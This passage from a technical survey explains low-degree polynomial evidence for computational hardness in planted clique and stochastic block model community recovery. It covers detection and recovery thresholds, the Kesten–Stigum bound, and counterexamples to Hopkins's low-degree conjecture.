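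The required multiple of log n depends on the strength of the signal. If the planted eigenvalue were 1.01 instead of 1.25, the degree would have to be about 1,390. No single multiple covers every case, so Hopkins set the benchmark slightly higher, at (log n)^(1+ε) for a small fixed ε. When polynomials of that degree fail, researchers take this as evidence that polynomial-time algorithms fail too.

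For slower algorithms, the heuristic matches degree D with a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Planted clique fits this pattern, since its degree of about (log n)² corresponds to the quasi-polynomial time of exhaustive search. So does sparse PCA, which looks for a direction of high variance involving only k of the n measured variables. When the signal is too weak to show up in the largest eigenvalue, polynomials of degree well below k²/n fail, and the best known algorithms take time roughly exponential in k²/n. Many other problems need a degree as large as a fixed power of n, so Wein counts planted clique among the easiest of the hard problems.

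Some high-degree polynomials can be computed quickly. For example, the determinant of an n × n matrix has degree n, but Gaussian elimination computes it in about n³ steps. The heuristic therefore assumes that such shortcuts do not help with natural inference problems. Hopkins's low-degree conjecture made this assumption precise for symmetric problems with noise, but counterexamples have since refuted its general form.

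### Which algorithms the polynomials imitate

The main argument for the heuristic is that low-degree polynomials can approximate most of the best algorithms known for these problems. Pattern counts are already polynomials. The trace calculation covers spectral methods, including those that use a matrix whose entries are polynomials in the data, as long as the informative eigenvalue exceeds the others by a fixed factor. Without that margin, isolating the largest eigenvalue takes a matrix power too high for a low-degree polynomial, and the approximation may fail.

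If each update in a message-passing algorithm is a polynomial, or close to one, then a polynomial of fixed degree can compute or approximate the result of a fixed number of rounds. But the degree can multiply with each round, so approximating an algorithm that needs many rounds can require a polynomial of high degree.

Montanari and Wein proved a much closer correspondence for rank-one matrix estimation. Every agent has a hidden value, and the observer sees a score for each pair, which is the scaled product of the two agents' values plus Gaussian noise. As Wein describes the result, no polynomial of constant degree achieves a lower mean squared error than approximate message passing, a version of message passing designed for dense data. The proof first shows that polynomials built from tree-shaped patterns do as well as all polynomials of the same degree, and then matches the tree-shaped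 ones with message passing. Nobody has yet extended the result to degrees that grow with n. It also does not carry over to planted clique, where polynomials built from patterns with loops can find cliques too small for message passing to find.

The method is also closely related to statistical-query algorithms, which cannot see individual samples and can only request approximate averages over them. *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (2020) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a lower bound for one class yields a lower bound for the other. Because a single network does not provide independent samples, the comparison uses a two-sided version of planted clique, in which each sample lists one vertex's links to N vertices on the other side. For a hidden group of K vertices, the low-degree bound again depends on K²/N.

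Wein notes that low-degree bounds are not known to rule out convex optimisation methods or Markov chains such as the Metropolis process. Sum-of-squares is a convex optimisation method, although the low-degree method grew out of attempts to prove the limits of sum-of-squares. One step in the proof that sum-of-squares fails on planted cliques much smaller than √n was to bound the low-degree advantage.

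### From detection to recovery

The advantage measures how well polynomials detect a structure. Schramm and Wein adapted the method to recovery in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020). In their version, a polynomial estimates x, which is 1 if a particular vertex belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. They measure difficulty by the smallest mean squared error that any polynomial of degree D can achieve. Always answering k/n, regardless of the network, gives an error of about k/n.

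For planted clique, the error changes abruptly when the clique size k is around √n. When k is n^a with a below 1/2, polynomials of degree up to nearly (log n)² have almost the same error as an estimate that ignores the network. When a is above 1/2, polynomials of some fixed degree bring the error below any chosen power of 1/n. Once the error is far below 1/n, rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 classifies every vertex correctly with high probability.

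The successful polynomial combines two simpler ones. The first takes the fraction of other vertices linked to the chosen vertex, subtracts 1/2 and multiplies by 2n/k. Its value averages 1 for a clique member and about 0 for an outsider, with a standard deviation of about √n/k, or 0.1 for a clique of 10,000 in a million vertices. The second moves values near 0 or 1 even closer to those numbers. For example, 3x² − 2x³ turns 0.1 into 0.028 and 0.9 into 0.972. For a clique of 1,000, however, the first polynomial's standard deviation is 1, as large as the difference between the averages for members and outsiders.

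The thresholds for detection and recovery coincide for planted clique, but they differ when the group is only slightly denser than its surroundings. Suppose that 10,000 agents in a million form a group in which each pair is linked with probability 0.525, while all other pairs are linked with probability 0.5. The group adds about 1.25 million links, or 3.5 standard deviations, so counting all the links detects the group fairly reliably. But each member has only about 250 extra links, or half a standard deviation, which is too few to distinguish members from outsiders.

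More elaborate polynomials do not solve the problem. Let s be the average ±1 entry for a pair inside the group, which is 0.05 in this example. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that low-degree polynomials cannot recover a group much larger than √n if s·k/√n is below 0.61, and in this example it is 0.5.

The pattern calculation shows why detection and recovery differ. Every link in a pattern now weakens the signal, so a pattern with v vertices and m links contributes about s^(2m)·(k²/n)^v to the squared advantage. When s is well above n/k², a single link contributes a large amount and detection is easy. A tree with v vertices has v−1 links, the fewest that can connect them, and trees of that size together contribute about (e·s²·k²/n)^v, apart from smaller factors. This grows with v only when s exceeds 0.61√n/k,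 which is exactly the limit for recovery. When k is much larger than √n, the detection threshold is much lower than the recovery threshold, and for s between them the link count alone makes the advantage large.

### Newer proofs for recovery

Limits on recovery are harder to prove than limits on detection because the links in a planted network are not independent. The products χ_S are uncorrelated in a null network but correlated in a planted one, so the exact formula for the smallest error requires inverting an enormous matrix of correlations.

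Schramm and Wein avoided this by averaging over the hidden memberships before squaring the polynomial, which replaces the matrix with a triangular one that is easy to invert. But positive and negative terms can cancel in the averaging, so the bound is sometimes weaker than it should be. A later method restores independence by treating the hidden memberships as extra variables alongside the original coin tosses. It gives sharp constants, including the 0.61 above, but each new model requires a special solution to a large system of equations.

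Carpentier and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2025. They consider only polynomials that do not change when the vertices are renumbered, since the best polynomial has this property. They then adjust the pattern counts so that they are almost uncorrelated in the planted network itself, which is possible when the signal is weak. The simple sum-of-squares formula from the detection problem then applies again, with an error that vanishes as n grows. The largest terms in the sum also show which pattern counts an algorithm should use. The method handles groups of exactly k members more easily than earlier methods did, but its bounds can be off by logarithmic factors, so it does not locate sharp thresholds.

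Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, instead derives the difficulty of recovery from the detection advantage. In one example, the planted submatrix problem, the data are a large matrix of Gaussian noise, and the entries in a hidden block of k rows and the matching columns have a slightly raised average. Suppose that a fast algorithm could partly recover the block. An observer can add fresh noise to the matrix in two different ways to make two copies whose noise is independent, then run the algorithm on the first copy and check its answer against the second. The answer matches the raised entries with at least some fixed probability if there is a block, but the chance of an equally good match is exponentially small if there is none.

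A fast recovery algorithm would therefore provide a fast test that almost never raises a false alarm. To show that no such test exists, Li considers a collection of M matrices of pure noise, except that one, at a random position, may contain a block. The test would work on the whole collection, because even M attempts would rarely produce a false alarm. But hiding one planted matrix among M divides the squared advantage's excess over 1 by M. If the squared advantage is 1,000 for a single matrix, it is about 1.001 for a collection of a million. The low-degree heuristic then predicts that no fast algorithm can detect the block in the collection.

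The argument works even when the advantage for a single matrix is large and detection is easy, as long as the advantage is much smaller than the inverse of the false-alarm rate. By this argument, recovery needs an advantage that grows exponentially, while detection needs only one that grows. For hidden blocks much larger than √n, Li concludes that recovery below the known algorithmic threshold takes time exponential in a power of n, the same power as in the best known algorithms. Unlike the bounds of Schramm and Wein, this conclusion covers every algorithm within the time limit, but it assumes the low-degree heuristic is correct for the collection of M matrices.

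## When can communities be recovered from a network of links?

The planted clique problem involves a single hidden group in a network where each vertex has links to about half of the others. Most records of contact are far sparser, with a handful of links per agent, and nearly every agent belongs to some community. The stochastic block model describes such networks and has a threshold above which fast algorithms recover the communities. Whether slower algorithms can succeed below the threshold depends on the number of communities.

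### A sparse network with hidden communities

In the symmetric stochastic block model, each of n vertices belongs to one of q communities, chosen uniformly at random. A link joins two vertices of the same community with probability a/n and two vertices of different communities with probability b/n. Dividing by n keeps the number of links per vertex roughly constant as the network grows. Two combinations of these parameters matter most:

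d = (a + (q−1)b)/q and λ = (a − b)/(a + (q−1)b).

The first is the average degree, the expected number of links per vertex. The second measures how much one link reveals about the communities at its two ends. Two linked vertices belong to the same community with probability (1 + (q−1)λ)/q. This probability is 1 when λ = 1 and 1/q, the value for two random vertices, when λ = 0. λ is negative if links are more common between communities than inside them.

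Exact recovery is impossible in such a sparse network because a fraction e^(−d) of the vertices, about 5% when d = 3, have no links. The usual aim is therefore weak recovery. We score an estimate by matching its communities to the true ones in the way that gives the most agreement, then computing the fraction of vertices placed correctly. Random guessing scores about 1/q.

### Following a label through the network

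Consider two networks with two communities each and the same average degree.

| | a = 5, b = 1 | a = 4, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree d | 3 | 3 |
| Share of links inside communities | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| λ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| dλ² | 4/3 | 1/3 |

Short loops are rare in a sparse random network, so the surroundings of a vertex almost always form a tree. About d^t vertices lie at distance t from the starting vertex. Each link multiplies the correlation with the starting vertex's community by λ, so the correlation at distance t is λ^t.

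Suppose someone told us the communities of all the vertices at distance t, and we had to guess the community of the starting vertex. We could count how many of them belong to each community. The starting vertex's own community would have an average surplus of d^t·λ^t. If the vertices were independent, the surplus would fluctuate by about √(d^t), so the squared ratio of signal to noise would be

(d^t·λ^t)² / d^t = (dλ²)^t.

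This grows with distance when dλ² is above 1 and vanishes when it is below 1.

The vertices are not independent, because a change of community near the start affects a whole branch. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (Ghandali, 2026) gives the ratio corrected for this dependence. Above the threshold, the squared ratio levels off at dλ² − 1 instead of growing, so even very distant vertices retain some information. Below the threshold, it still shrinks geometrically. At distance 10, each of our two networks has about 59,000 vertices. In the first, the average surplus is 1,024 and the fluctuation about 1,700. In the second, the average surplus is 1 and the fluctuation about 300.

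The condition dλ² = 1 is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, named after two mathematicians who found it in 1966 while studying branching populations with several types of individual. When a is larger than b, we can also write dλ² > 1 as

(a − b)/q > √d.

The left side is the number of extra links that a vertex has to its own community compared with any other, and √d is the standard deviation of its total number of links. A vertex has 2 extra links in the first network, which is more than √3 ≈ 1.73, and 1 in the second, which is less. The √n threshold for planted clique has the same form, since a clique member has k/2 extra links and the standard deviation is √n/2.

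### Algorithms that start without any labels

In practice nobody supplies the distant labels. In *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011), Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues proposed belief propagation, an algorithm that does not need them. It stores two messages for each link, one in each direction. The message from i to j estimates i's community using only i's other links. Otherwise, j's message to i would come back to j as apparent confirmation. The algorithm repeatedly recomputes every message from the neighbouring ones until they stop changing.

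If every message gives each community a probability of 1/q, the update changes nothing. Newman (2022) explains in *Message passing methods on complex networks* how a phase transition occurs where this uninformative solution becomes unstable. In the block model, each round of updates multiplies small random deviations from 1/q by about |λ|√d, which exceeds 1 exactly when dλ² does. This factor is 1.15 in the first network, where the deviations grow until they reveal the communities, and 0.58 in the second, where they die out.

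To first order, these deviations evolve according to the non-backtracking matrix, which has one row and one column for each direction of each link. An entry is 1 if a path can continue from one link to the next without turning straight back. Most of the matrix's eigenvalues lie within √d of zero, while those that carry information about the communities are close to dλ. These lie outside that range when dλ > √d, which is again the Kesten–Stigum condition.

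The plain matrix of links works badly in sparse networks because its leading eigenvectors concentrate on the few vertices with the most links. Ghandali compared methods on simulated networks of 50,000 vertices with two communities, d = 3 and dλ² = 2. The plain matrix placed 50.3% of the vertices correctly, no better than guessing. The Bethe Hessian, a smaller matrix closely related to the non-backtracking one, placed 87.6% correctly, and belief propagation 89.5%. These simulations come from a single-author preprint from October 2026 and are too recent for others to have repeated, but the results agree with established theory.

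These methods assume that a and b are known. When they are not, a common approach is to start from a guess and alternate between estimating the communities and re-estimating the parameters. Ghandali proves that this fails if the guess for λ is too low, because belief propagation then stays at the uninformative solution, where re-estimation leaves λ unchanged for any network. In 16 simulated networks, λ never moved from a low guess, even though eight of the networks were well above the threshold. A high guess led to the right value in those eight, but in the six networks below the threshold it always led to an estimate of dλ² between 1.06 and 1.09, which would wrongly suggest that the communities were just recoverable.

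### Two, three and four communities

Decelle and colleagues used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics to predict that fast recovery is possible above the Kesten–Stigum threshold and impossible below it. For two communities, Massoulié, and separately Mossel, Neeman and Sly, later proved that polynomial-time algorithms achieve weak recovery everywhere above the threshold. Mossel, Neeman and Sly also proved that below it, no algorithm can achieve weak recovery, however long it runs. In that range, no test can reliably distinguish the network from an Erdős–Rényi graph. The information and computational thresholds therefore coincide for two communities, so there is no gap.

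Abbe and Sandon later found polynomial-time algorithms that work above the threshold for any fixed number of communities. For three or four communities, Mossel, Sly and Sohn proved in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) that recovery is impossible below the threshold if the average degree is large enough, but their theorem does not settle the question for smaller degrees.

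### Why a gap opens at five communities

The derivation above used a simple count of the labels at distance t. With two communities, no other function of those labels retains information below the threshold dλ² = 1, but with five or more, some more complicated functions do, so the information threshold is strictly lower.

A count of possible labellings, like the count of cliques earlier, shows how this can happen. The calculation is easiest when a = 0, so that no link ever joins two members of the same community. This is called planted colouring, because giving each community a colour ensures that linked vertices always differ. An exhaustive search looks for a labelling with this property. In a labelling unrelated to the true one, each link has a chance of 1/q of falling inside a community. There are about nd/2 links and qⁿ labellings, so the expected number of unrelated labellings that pass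 is roughly

qⁿ · (1 − 1/q)^(nd/2).

In planted colouring with q colours and average degree d, the expected number of proper colourings unrelated to the planted one tends to zero once d exceeds 2 ln q / ln(q/(q−1)). Above that value, any proper colouring that an exhaustive search finds must resemble the planted one. The Kesten–Stigum threshold is dλ² = 1, where λ is the second eigenvalue of the colour transition matrix. For planted colouring λ = −1/(q−1), so the threshold is d = (q−1)².

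| Communities | Degree at which the count guarantees that exhaustive search works | Kesten–Stigum threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 81 |

With five communities, exhaustive search works at average degrees between 14.4 and 16, where no fast algorithm is known. Such a range still exists when a is small but positive. The count does not settle whether there is one for four communities, since exhaustive search might also work at degrees below 9.6.

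The same reasoning applies when links are more common inside communities. If p = (1 + (q−1)λ)/q is the share of links inside communities, exhaustive search works when

(d/2) · [p ln(pq) + (1−p) ln((1−p)q/(q−1))] > ln q.

The bracket measures how unlikely it is that an unrelated labelling would put so many links inside its communities. For large d and small λ, the condition simplifies to dλ² > 4 ln q/(q−1). The right side is 1.02 for 10 communities, 0.96 for 11 and 0.19 for 100. These values agree with a 2016 theorem by Banks, Moore, Neeman and Netrapalli, which established a gap for 5 or more communities when links are more likely between communities, and for 11 or more when links are more likely within them. Mossel, Sly and Sohn later extended the result to every q of 5 or more. The gap widens with q because the number of labellings adds only ln q to the difficulty per vertex, while a smaller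 and smaller share of the links falls inside the communities of an unrelated labelling.

For example, suppose a million agents form 100 communities of about 10,000, and each agent has 15 contacts on average, 3.9 of them in its own community, compared with 0.15 expected by chance. Then λ is 0.25 and dλ² is 0.94. The left side of the condition is 4.67, which is more than ln 100 (4.61), so the record contains enough information to recover the communities partially. But dλ² is below the threshold for every known fast algorithm.

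Ghandali's simulations tested belief propagation near the threshold on networks with 50,000 vertices, five communities and a = 1, varying b to change dλ². The table shows the percentage of vertices assigned to the right community. Guessing would get 20% right.

| dλ² | Bethe Hessian | Belief propagation, random start | Belief propagation, started at the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
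| 0.88 | 22 | 22 | 82 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 24 | 91 |
| 1.00 | 26 | 93 | 93 |
| 1.50 | 69 | 99 | 99 |

At dλ² = 0.88 and 0.95, the algorithm has two stable solutions on the same network, one close to the truth and one uninformative. From a random start, it always reaches the uninformative one. At the threshold, the uninformative solution becomes unstable and accuracy jumps from 24% to 93%. With two communities there is no second stable solution, so accuracy rises gradually, from 50% at the threshold to 64% at dλ² = 1.1 and 80% at 1.5.

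A stable solution near the truth does not prove that the data determine the communities. In planted colouring with five communities, the true labelling becomes stable at an average degree of about 12.8, as Decelle and colleagues predicted, but the count guarantees success for exhaustive search only from 14.4. Ghandali credits Banks and co-authors with proving a gap for the networks in the table. The count does not prove this gap, because when a = 1 it requires an average degree of 18.1, which is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 17.9. The proof for these networks therefore comes from Mossel, Sly and Sohn, and it does not establish whether the window extends down to 0.95.

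The simulations also included Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one vertex's community based on its neighbours' communities. At dλ² = 1.5, it was no better than guessing after 30,000 passes through the network, while belief propagation needed only about 50 rounds. Gibbs sampling fails even where the problem is easy, as the Metropolis process does on planted cliques.

### Evidence that fast recovery fails below the threshold

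Most of the evidence for the gap comes from bounds on low-degree polynomials. Hopkins and Steurer published early bounds of this kind for the block model in 2017. Below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, the low-degree advantage stays bounded when the number of communities is fixed, so the low-degree heuristic predicts that no fast test can distinguish with near certainty between the network and an Erdős–Rényi graph.

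This does not rule out every useful test, as counts of cycles show. An Erdős–Rényi graph of average degree d contains about d^k/(2k) cycles of length k. Communities multiply this number by 1 + (q−1)λ^k, which shifts it by

(q−1)·(dλ²)^(k/2) / √(2k)

standard deviations. The shift shrinks with k when dλ² is below 1 and eventually grows when it is above 1. Below the threshold, cycles of all lengths together therefore carry only a limited amount of evidence, but that amount is not zero.

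A network with 10 communities, d = 4 and λ = 0.45 has dλ² = 0.81. It contains 19.4 triangles on average, compared with 10.7 in an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density. A test that reports communities when it finds 15 or more triangles errs about 13% of the time on either kind of network. This error rate does not fall in larger networks, because neither average depends on n.

The triangle test complicates deriving the hardness of recovery from the hardness of detection. A recovery algorithm that succeeds with some constant probability would yield a test that is right more often than chance, but counting triangles already provides such a test below the threshold, so the existence of the recovery algorithm would not lead to a contradiction.

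*Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model* (Ding, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by dividing the links at random into two sets, so that an answer computed from one can be checked against the other. Li later borrowed this step. In both arguments, a fast recovery algorithm would then yield a test with a false alarm rate so low that triangle counts cannot match it.

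Ding and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed number of communities and dλ² of at most 0.99, no algorithm running in time exp(n^0.99) achieves a correlation of n^(−0.49) with the true communities. Random guessing already achieves about n^(−0.5), so below the threshold fast algorithms would do almost no better than guessing. The result depends on a strengthened low-degree conjecture that also covers tests with a low but constant success rate. Its proposers had already revised it once, after Ansh Nagda refuted the original version with algorithms that exploit rare events.

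In concurrent work, Sohn and Wein proved, without assuming any conjecture, that polynomials of degree up to a small power of n cannot achieve weak recovery below the threshold. Their theorem does not cover other algorithms.

### When the number of communities grows

These results treat q as fixed while n grows, but in a large population the number of communities may grow too. Chin, Mossel and colleagues studied this case in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) and found that the behaviour changes when q passes √n.

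The Kesten–Stigum threshold still holds if q is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero. Chin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works above the threshold. Below it, they consider the simpler task of deciding whether two given vertices belong to the same community. They prove that the correlation between the right answer and any polynomial of degree up to a small power of n is at most a constant times √(q/n). For 100 communities among a million vertices, √(q/n) is 0.01. The proof assumes that a is not negligible compared with b, so it does not cover planted colouring.

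Detection becomes easy in this setting, because the number of triangles increases with q. In the example of a million agents in 100 communities, the network has about 1,430 triangles, while an Erdős–Rényi graph would have about 560, with a standard deviation of 24. An observer who counted the triangles could be practically certain that communities exist, but low-degree polynomials could not determine which agents belong to each one.

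The barrier also affects estimating how likely each pair of agents is to be linked. For dense networks of n agents in q communities, the best polynomial-time method known has a mean squared error of order q/n per pair, while exhaustive search achieves about q²/n² + (ln q)/n. With a million agents and 100 communities, the error from exhaustive search is about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. Chin and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomials cannot improve on q/n by more than a constant factor when q is well below √n.

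When q is well above √n, recovery below the Kesten–Stigum threshold becomes possible in polynomial time. A calculation by Ghandali gives the reason. To decide whether two vertices share a community, we can count the walks of length k between them. If they do share one, the count has an average excess of about q(dλ)^k/n. Its fluctuation is about √(d^k/n), so the ratio of signal to noise is

(dλ²)^(k/2) · q/√n.

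With few communities, the factor q/√n is tiny, and a single pair provides almost no information. An algorithm must then combine evidence from ever larger neighbourhoods, which works only when dλ² is above 1. If q is much larger than √n, the factor is large. The ratio still falls as the walk length k grows when dλ² is below 1, but it starts high enough that shorter walks carry a usable signal.

The walks also have to be long enough to connect most members of a community, which requires (dλ)^k to be about n/q, the size of the community. If we write q = n^χ, a suitable length exists when

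dλ^(1/χ) > 1.

This condition matches the Kesten–Stigum condition at χ = 1/2. For larger χ it is weaker, and as χ approaches 1 it approaches dλ > 1. No algorithm, however slow, achieves weak recovery when dλ is below 1. Chin and colleagues prove that exhaustive search succeeds when dλ is above 14, so the information threshold lies between 1 and 14, but its exact value is unknown.

The algorithm first draws a random set of vertices and picks q of those with the most links as representatives. With high probability, at least a quarter of the communities then have exactly one representative. The algorithm tests every remaining vertex against each representative using a weighted walk count, and assigns it to one that passes. Below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, a single count is not reliable enough, so the algorithm divides the network into many pieces and combines their results.

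Dividing the network weakens the signal in each piece, so the theorem requires dλ^(1/χ) to exceed C(log d)² for some constant C. This is hard to satisfy below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, where dλ² is less than 1. If q = n^(2/3), for example, dλ^1.5 is then less than d^(1/4), which is below (log d)² for all degrees from 4 to about 200 billion. The theorem shows that the threshold is not always a barrier, but unless C is less than 1, it guarantees nothing below the threshold for networks of realistic density.

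Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen studied the same question in *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (2025) and its sequel, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025). According to Ghandali, they proved low-degree lower bounds at the new threshold and found algorithms that match them up to logarithmic factors. The case where q is close to √n remains open.

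Ghandali also tested walk counts on 341 simulated networks with average degrees of 4, 9 and 16. For each of 50 vertices per network, the method ranked all other vertices and selected as many of the top-ranked ones as there were other members in that vertex's community. In networks of 300,000 vertices with d = 4 and dλ² of about 0.75, this found 23% of the true members when there were 24,000 communities of about 12 vertices each, compared with 13% using direct neighbours alone. With only 44 communities, the method found 3.5%, barely more than the 2.3% expected by chance. The signal strength needed to find 20% of the members varied with d roughly as predicted for χ up to 0.7. The prediction failed at χ = 0.8, probably because communities of about ten members are too small for a theory that assumes large numbers.

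### Small communities among large ones

In the symmetric model, all communities have the same size and become recoverable at the same threshold. Real networks often have a few large communities and many small ones. *Detectability of minority communities in networks* (Li and Peel, 2026) showed that an algorithm can achieve weak recovery in such a network and still miss the small communities completely, because correctly placing members of the large ones is enough to do better than guessing.

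An analysis of clustering with the Bethe Hessian when some communities are large and others small found up to three phases above the Kesten–Stigum threshold. In the first, the algorithm finds only the large communities and assigns the members of the small ones to them. In the second, it separates the small communities from the large ones but merges them into a single group. In the third, it finds each small community separately.

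The condition for the third phase has the same form as the Kesten–Stigum condition. If a small community has k members, and the link probabilities inside and outside communities are p_in and p_out, k(p_in − p_out) must exceed about √d. Each member therefore needs more than about √d extra links to its own community. One of Li and Peel's experiments used 6,000 vertices with d = 5, two large and two small communities, and a difference of 0.0019 between the link probabilities, so the condition requires about 1,180 members per small community. When the small communities had 750 members each, the algorithm spread their members evenly across the two large ones. With 1,170 members, it merged the two small communities into one group, and with 1,320 it found all four communities.

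These boundaries apply to one spectral method, not to fast algorithms in general. Belief propagation did as well or better in the same experiments, possibly because it also uses the fact that members of small communities have fewer links on average. The results also depended on how the algorithm chose the number of communities, which the observer did not know. In this model a small community still contains a fixed share of the network, so the analysis does not extend to a group of 60 agents in a million.

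## How far can the evidence for hardness be trusted?

A low-degree bound proves only that low-degree polynomials fail. Concluding that every fast algorithm fails requires a further assumption, which Hopkins stated as a precise conjecture in his 2018 thesis. The general form of that conjecture is false, so how strongly a low-degree bound supports hardness now depends partly on how closely the problem resembles the counterexamples.

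### The conditions in Hopkins's conjecture

The conjecture concerns detection. In its graph version, the data are the links among n vertices, and the low-degree advantage stays bounded for polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c), for some fixed c above zero. The conjecture predicts that no polynomial-time test then achieves strong detection, under three conditions:

- The null distribution is uniform, with an independent fair coin toss for each pair of vertices.
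- Relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution.
- The test has to work on noisy data, in which fresh coin tosses replace a fixed fraction ε of the planted network's entries.

A broader version also covers slower algorithms, using the heuristic's match between degree D and a running time of about n^D.

Each condition excludes a known method that succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail. The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Suppose there are 100,000 equations in 10,000 unknown bits, each giving whether the sum of three randomly chosen bits is even or odd. In the planted case, some hidden assignment of the bits satisfies every equation. In the null case, the answers are random, and almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. Gaussian elimination quickly distinguishes the two cases, but according to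 Wein, low-degree polynomials fail until the number of equations reaches about n^1.5, where n is the number of unknown bits. Here that is a million equations.

Elimination works only on exact data. If 1% of the equations are wrong, a set of 10,000 equations is free of errors with probability about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the method almost never finds the hidden assignment. Researchers believe the noisy problem is hard up to about n^1.5 equations, which matches the prediction from the polynomials.

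Lattice basis reduction searches for short vectors among the whole-number combinations of given vectors. It can find a vector of +1s and −1s hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space for every d up to n−1, whereas low-degree polynomials need d to be well below √n. But lattice basis reduction, too, tolerates very little noise.

The symmetry condition excludes an example based on error-correcting codes that Holmgren and Wein published in 2021. A code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in enough places for a decoder to recover a codeword after some of its bits have flipped. In a suitable code, any small set of bits from a random codeword behaves like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the codeword from a random string. A decoder can distinguish them even with some noise, because a slightly corrupted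 codeword is still close to the code and a random string is almost always far from it. However, the decoder needs the position of each bit, and random relabelling removes that information.

The condition on the null distribution excludes, among other things, data with very heavy tails. If extreme values are common enough, a polynomial in the data may not have a finite average.

Planted clique itself does not meet the noise condition. A clique of 60 members has 1,770 links, and replacing 1% of them with fresh coin tosses would remove about nine. So even if the conjecture were true, it would apply only to nearly complete groups, not to exact cliques.

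### A counterexample in quasi-polynomial time

Buhai and colleagues met all three conditions in 2025 by hiding a code in a graph in a way that survives relabelling. Their graphs encode a secret polynomial over a finite field. Each ordinary vertex's links to a set of about log n special vertices give, in binary, a point and the polynomial's value at that point. Together, the ordinary vertices supply many point–value pairs from the same polynomial.

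Noise at rate ε corrupts most of these pairs, leaving a fraction of about n^(−O(ε)) intact. That is enough for list decoding, which returns a short list of all polynomials that fit unusually many pairs. On a null graph, no polynomial fits that well. Because the special vertices and their order are unknown, the test tries every ordered choice of about log n vertices, which takes n^O(log n) steps.

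Every real polynomial of degree up to n^(1−O(ε)) in the link variables has the same average on these graphs as on a null graph. The advantage is therefore zero under the common convention of subtracting the constant polynomial's contribution. Under the broader conjecture, detection would take nearly exponential time, but it can be done in quasi-polynomial time. The search over special vertices still takes longer than polynomial time, so it does not refute the polynomial-time conjecture.

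In a second example, the data are matrices of real numbers. The low-degree advantage vanishes up to a degree of about n^(1/3), but the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two distributions even with added noise. The entries of the null matrix are not independent, so this example does not contradict Hopkins's conjecture. But it undermines the common belief that low-degree polynomials can match any simple spectral test. Researchers have often applied the low-degree method to other problems whose null distribution lacks independence.

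### Points at the origin

These examples rely on codes, which rarely occur in statistical data by accident. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example that is harder to dismiss as contrived. In robust subspace recovery, the task is to decide whether an unusually large share of many points in n-dimensional space lie in some subspace of much lower dimension.

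In the simplest case, this subspace is the origin. Under the null distribution, each point is a random Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale, so the points vary widely in length but none is at the origin. Under the planted distribution, a fraction n^(−c) of the points are at the origin. With n = 10,000 dimensions and c = 1/2, this fraction is 1%, and the theorem's sample size is about 920 points, so about nine of them are at the origin. A test can distinguish the two cases by counting these points in one pass through the data, but for a suitable choice of the other points, the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order √n/log n.

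The test still works if every point moves slightly or if null points replace a fraction of the planted ones. It relies on anti-concentration, meaning the null distribution puts little probability in any small region, so a cluster there is suspicious. Polynomials detect such clusters poorly because high powers of the data depend mainly on large values, and points at the origin add nothing to them.

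This problem also falls outside Hopkins's exact conjecture, because the coordinates of a null point share a scale and so are not independent. But statisticians already studied robust subspace recovery for its own sake, and the test uses no algebraic code.

### A counterexample in linear time

Mao refuted the polynomial-time conjecture in July 2026 with graphs that satisfy all three of its conditions. The construction depends on a fixed integer g ≥ 3, and all its arithmetic is modulo 2.

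1. Each vertex gets a short label, whose length is a multiple of log n bits.
2. A fixed list of polynomials of degree at most g turns each label into a much longer string, of about (log n)^g bits. Mao proves that one can choose the polynomials and labels so that no small set of strings adds up to zero.
3. Coin tosses fill a symmetric table B that has a row and a column for each position in the long strings, with zeros on the diagonal.
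4. To decide whether to link two vertices, we add up the entries of B in the rows where one vertex's string has a 1 and the columns where the other's has a 1. A total of 1 means a link, and a total of 0 means none.
5. A random relabelling hides which vertex received which label.

A small set of pairs involves few vertices, and the strings of those vertices are linearly independent, so the links between them are distributed exactly like independent fair coin tosses. This holds for any set of up to about (log n)^(g−1) pairs, so the advantage is zero up to that degree. With g = 3, the degree is of order (log n)², as in the bound for planted clique, and a larger g raises the power of log n.

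Relatively few coin tosses nevertheless determine the whole network of about n²/2 pairs, and a fast test can detect this redundancy. The test picks a multiple of log n vertices as anchors and √n other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it records the links to the anchors as a column of bits. It extends each column with the products of small sets of those bits until each column has more entries than there are columns. It then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the columns are linearly independent.

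In a null graph, the √n columns are almost always linearly independent. In a planted graph, each bit in the original column is a polynomial of degree at most g in the other vertex's short label, so a product of s such bits has degree at most g·s. If s is small enough, the space of all polynomials up to that degree has dimension well below √n. The √n columns must then be linearly dependent, and the test classifies the graph as planted. The procedure takes about n² steps, which is linear in the size of the record.

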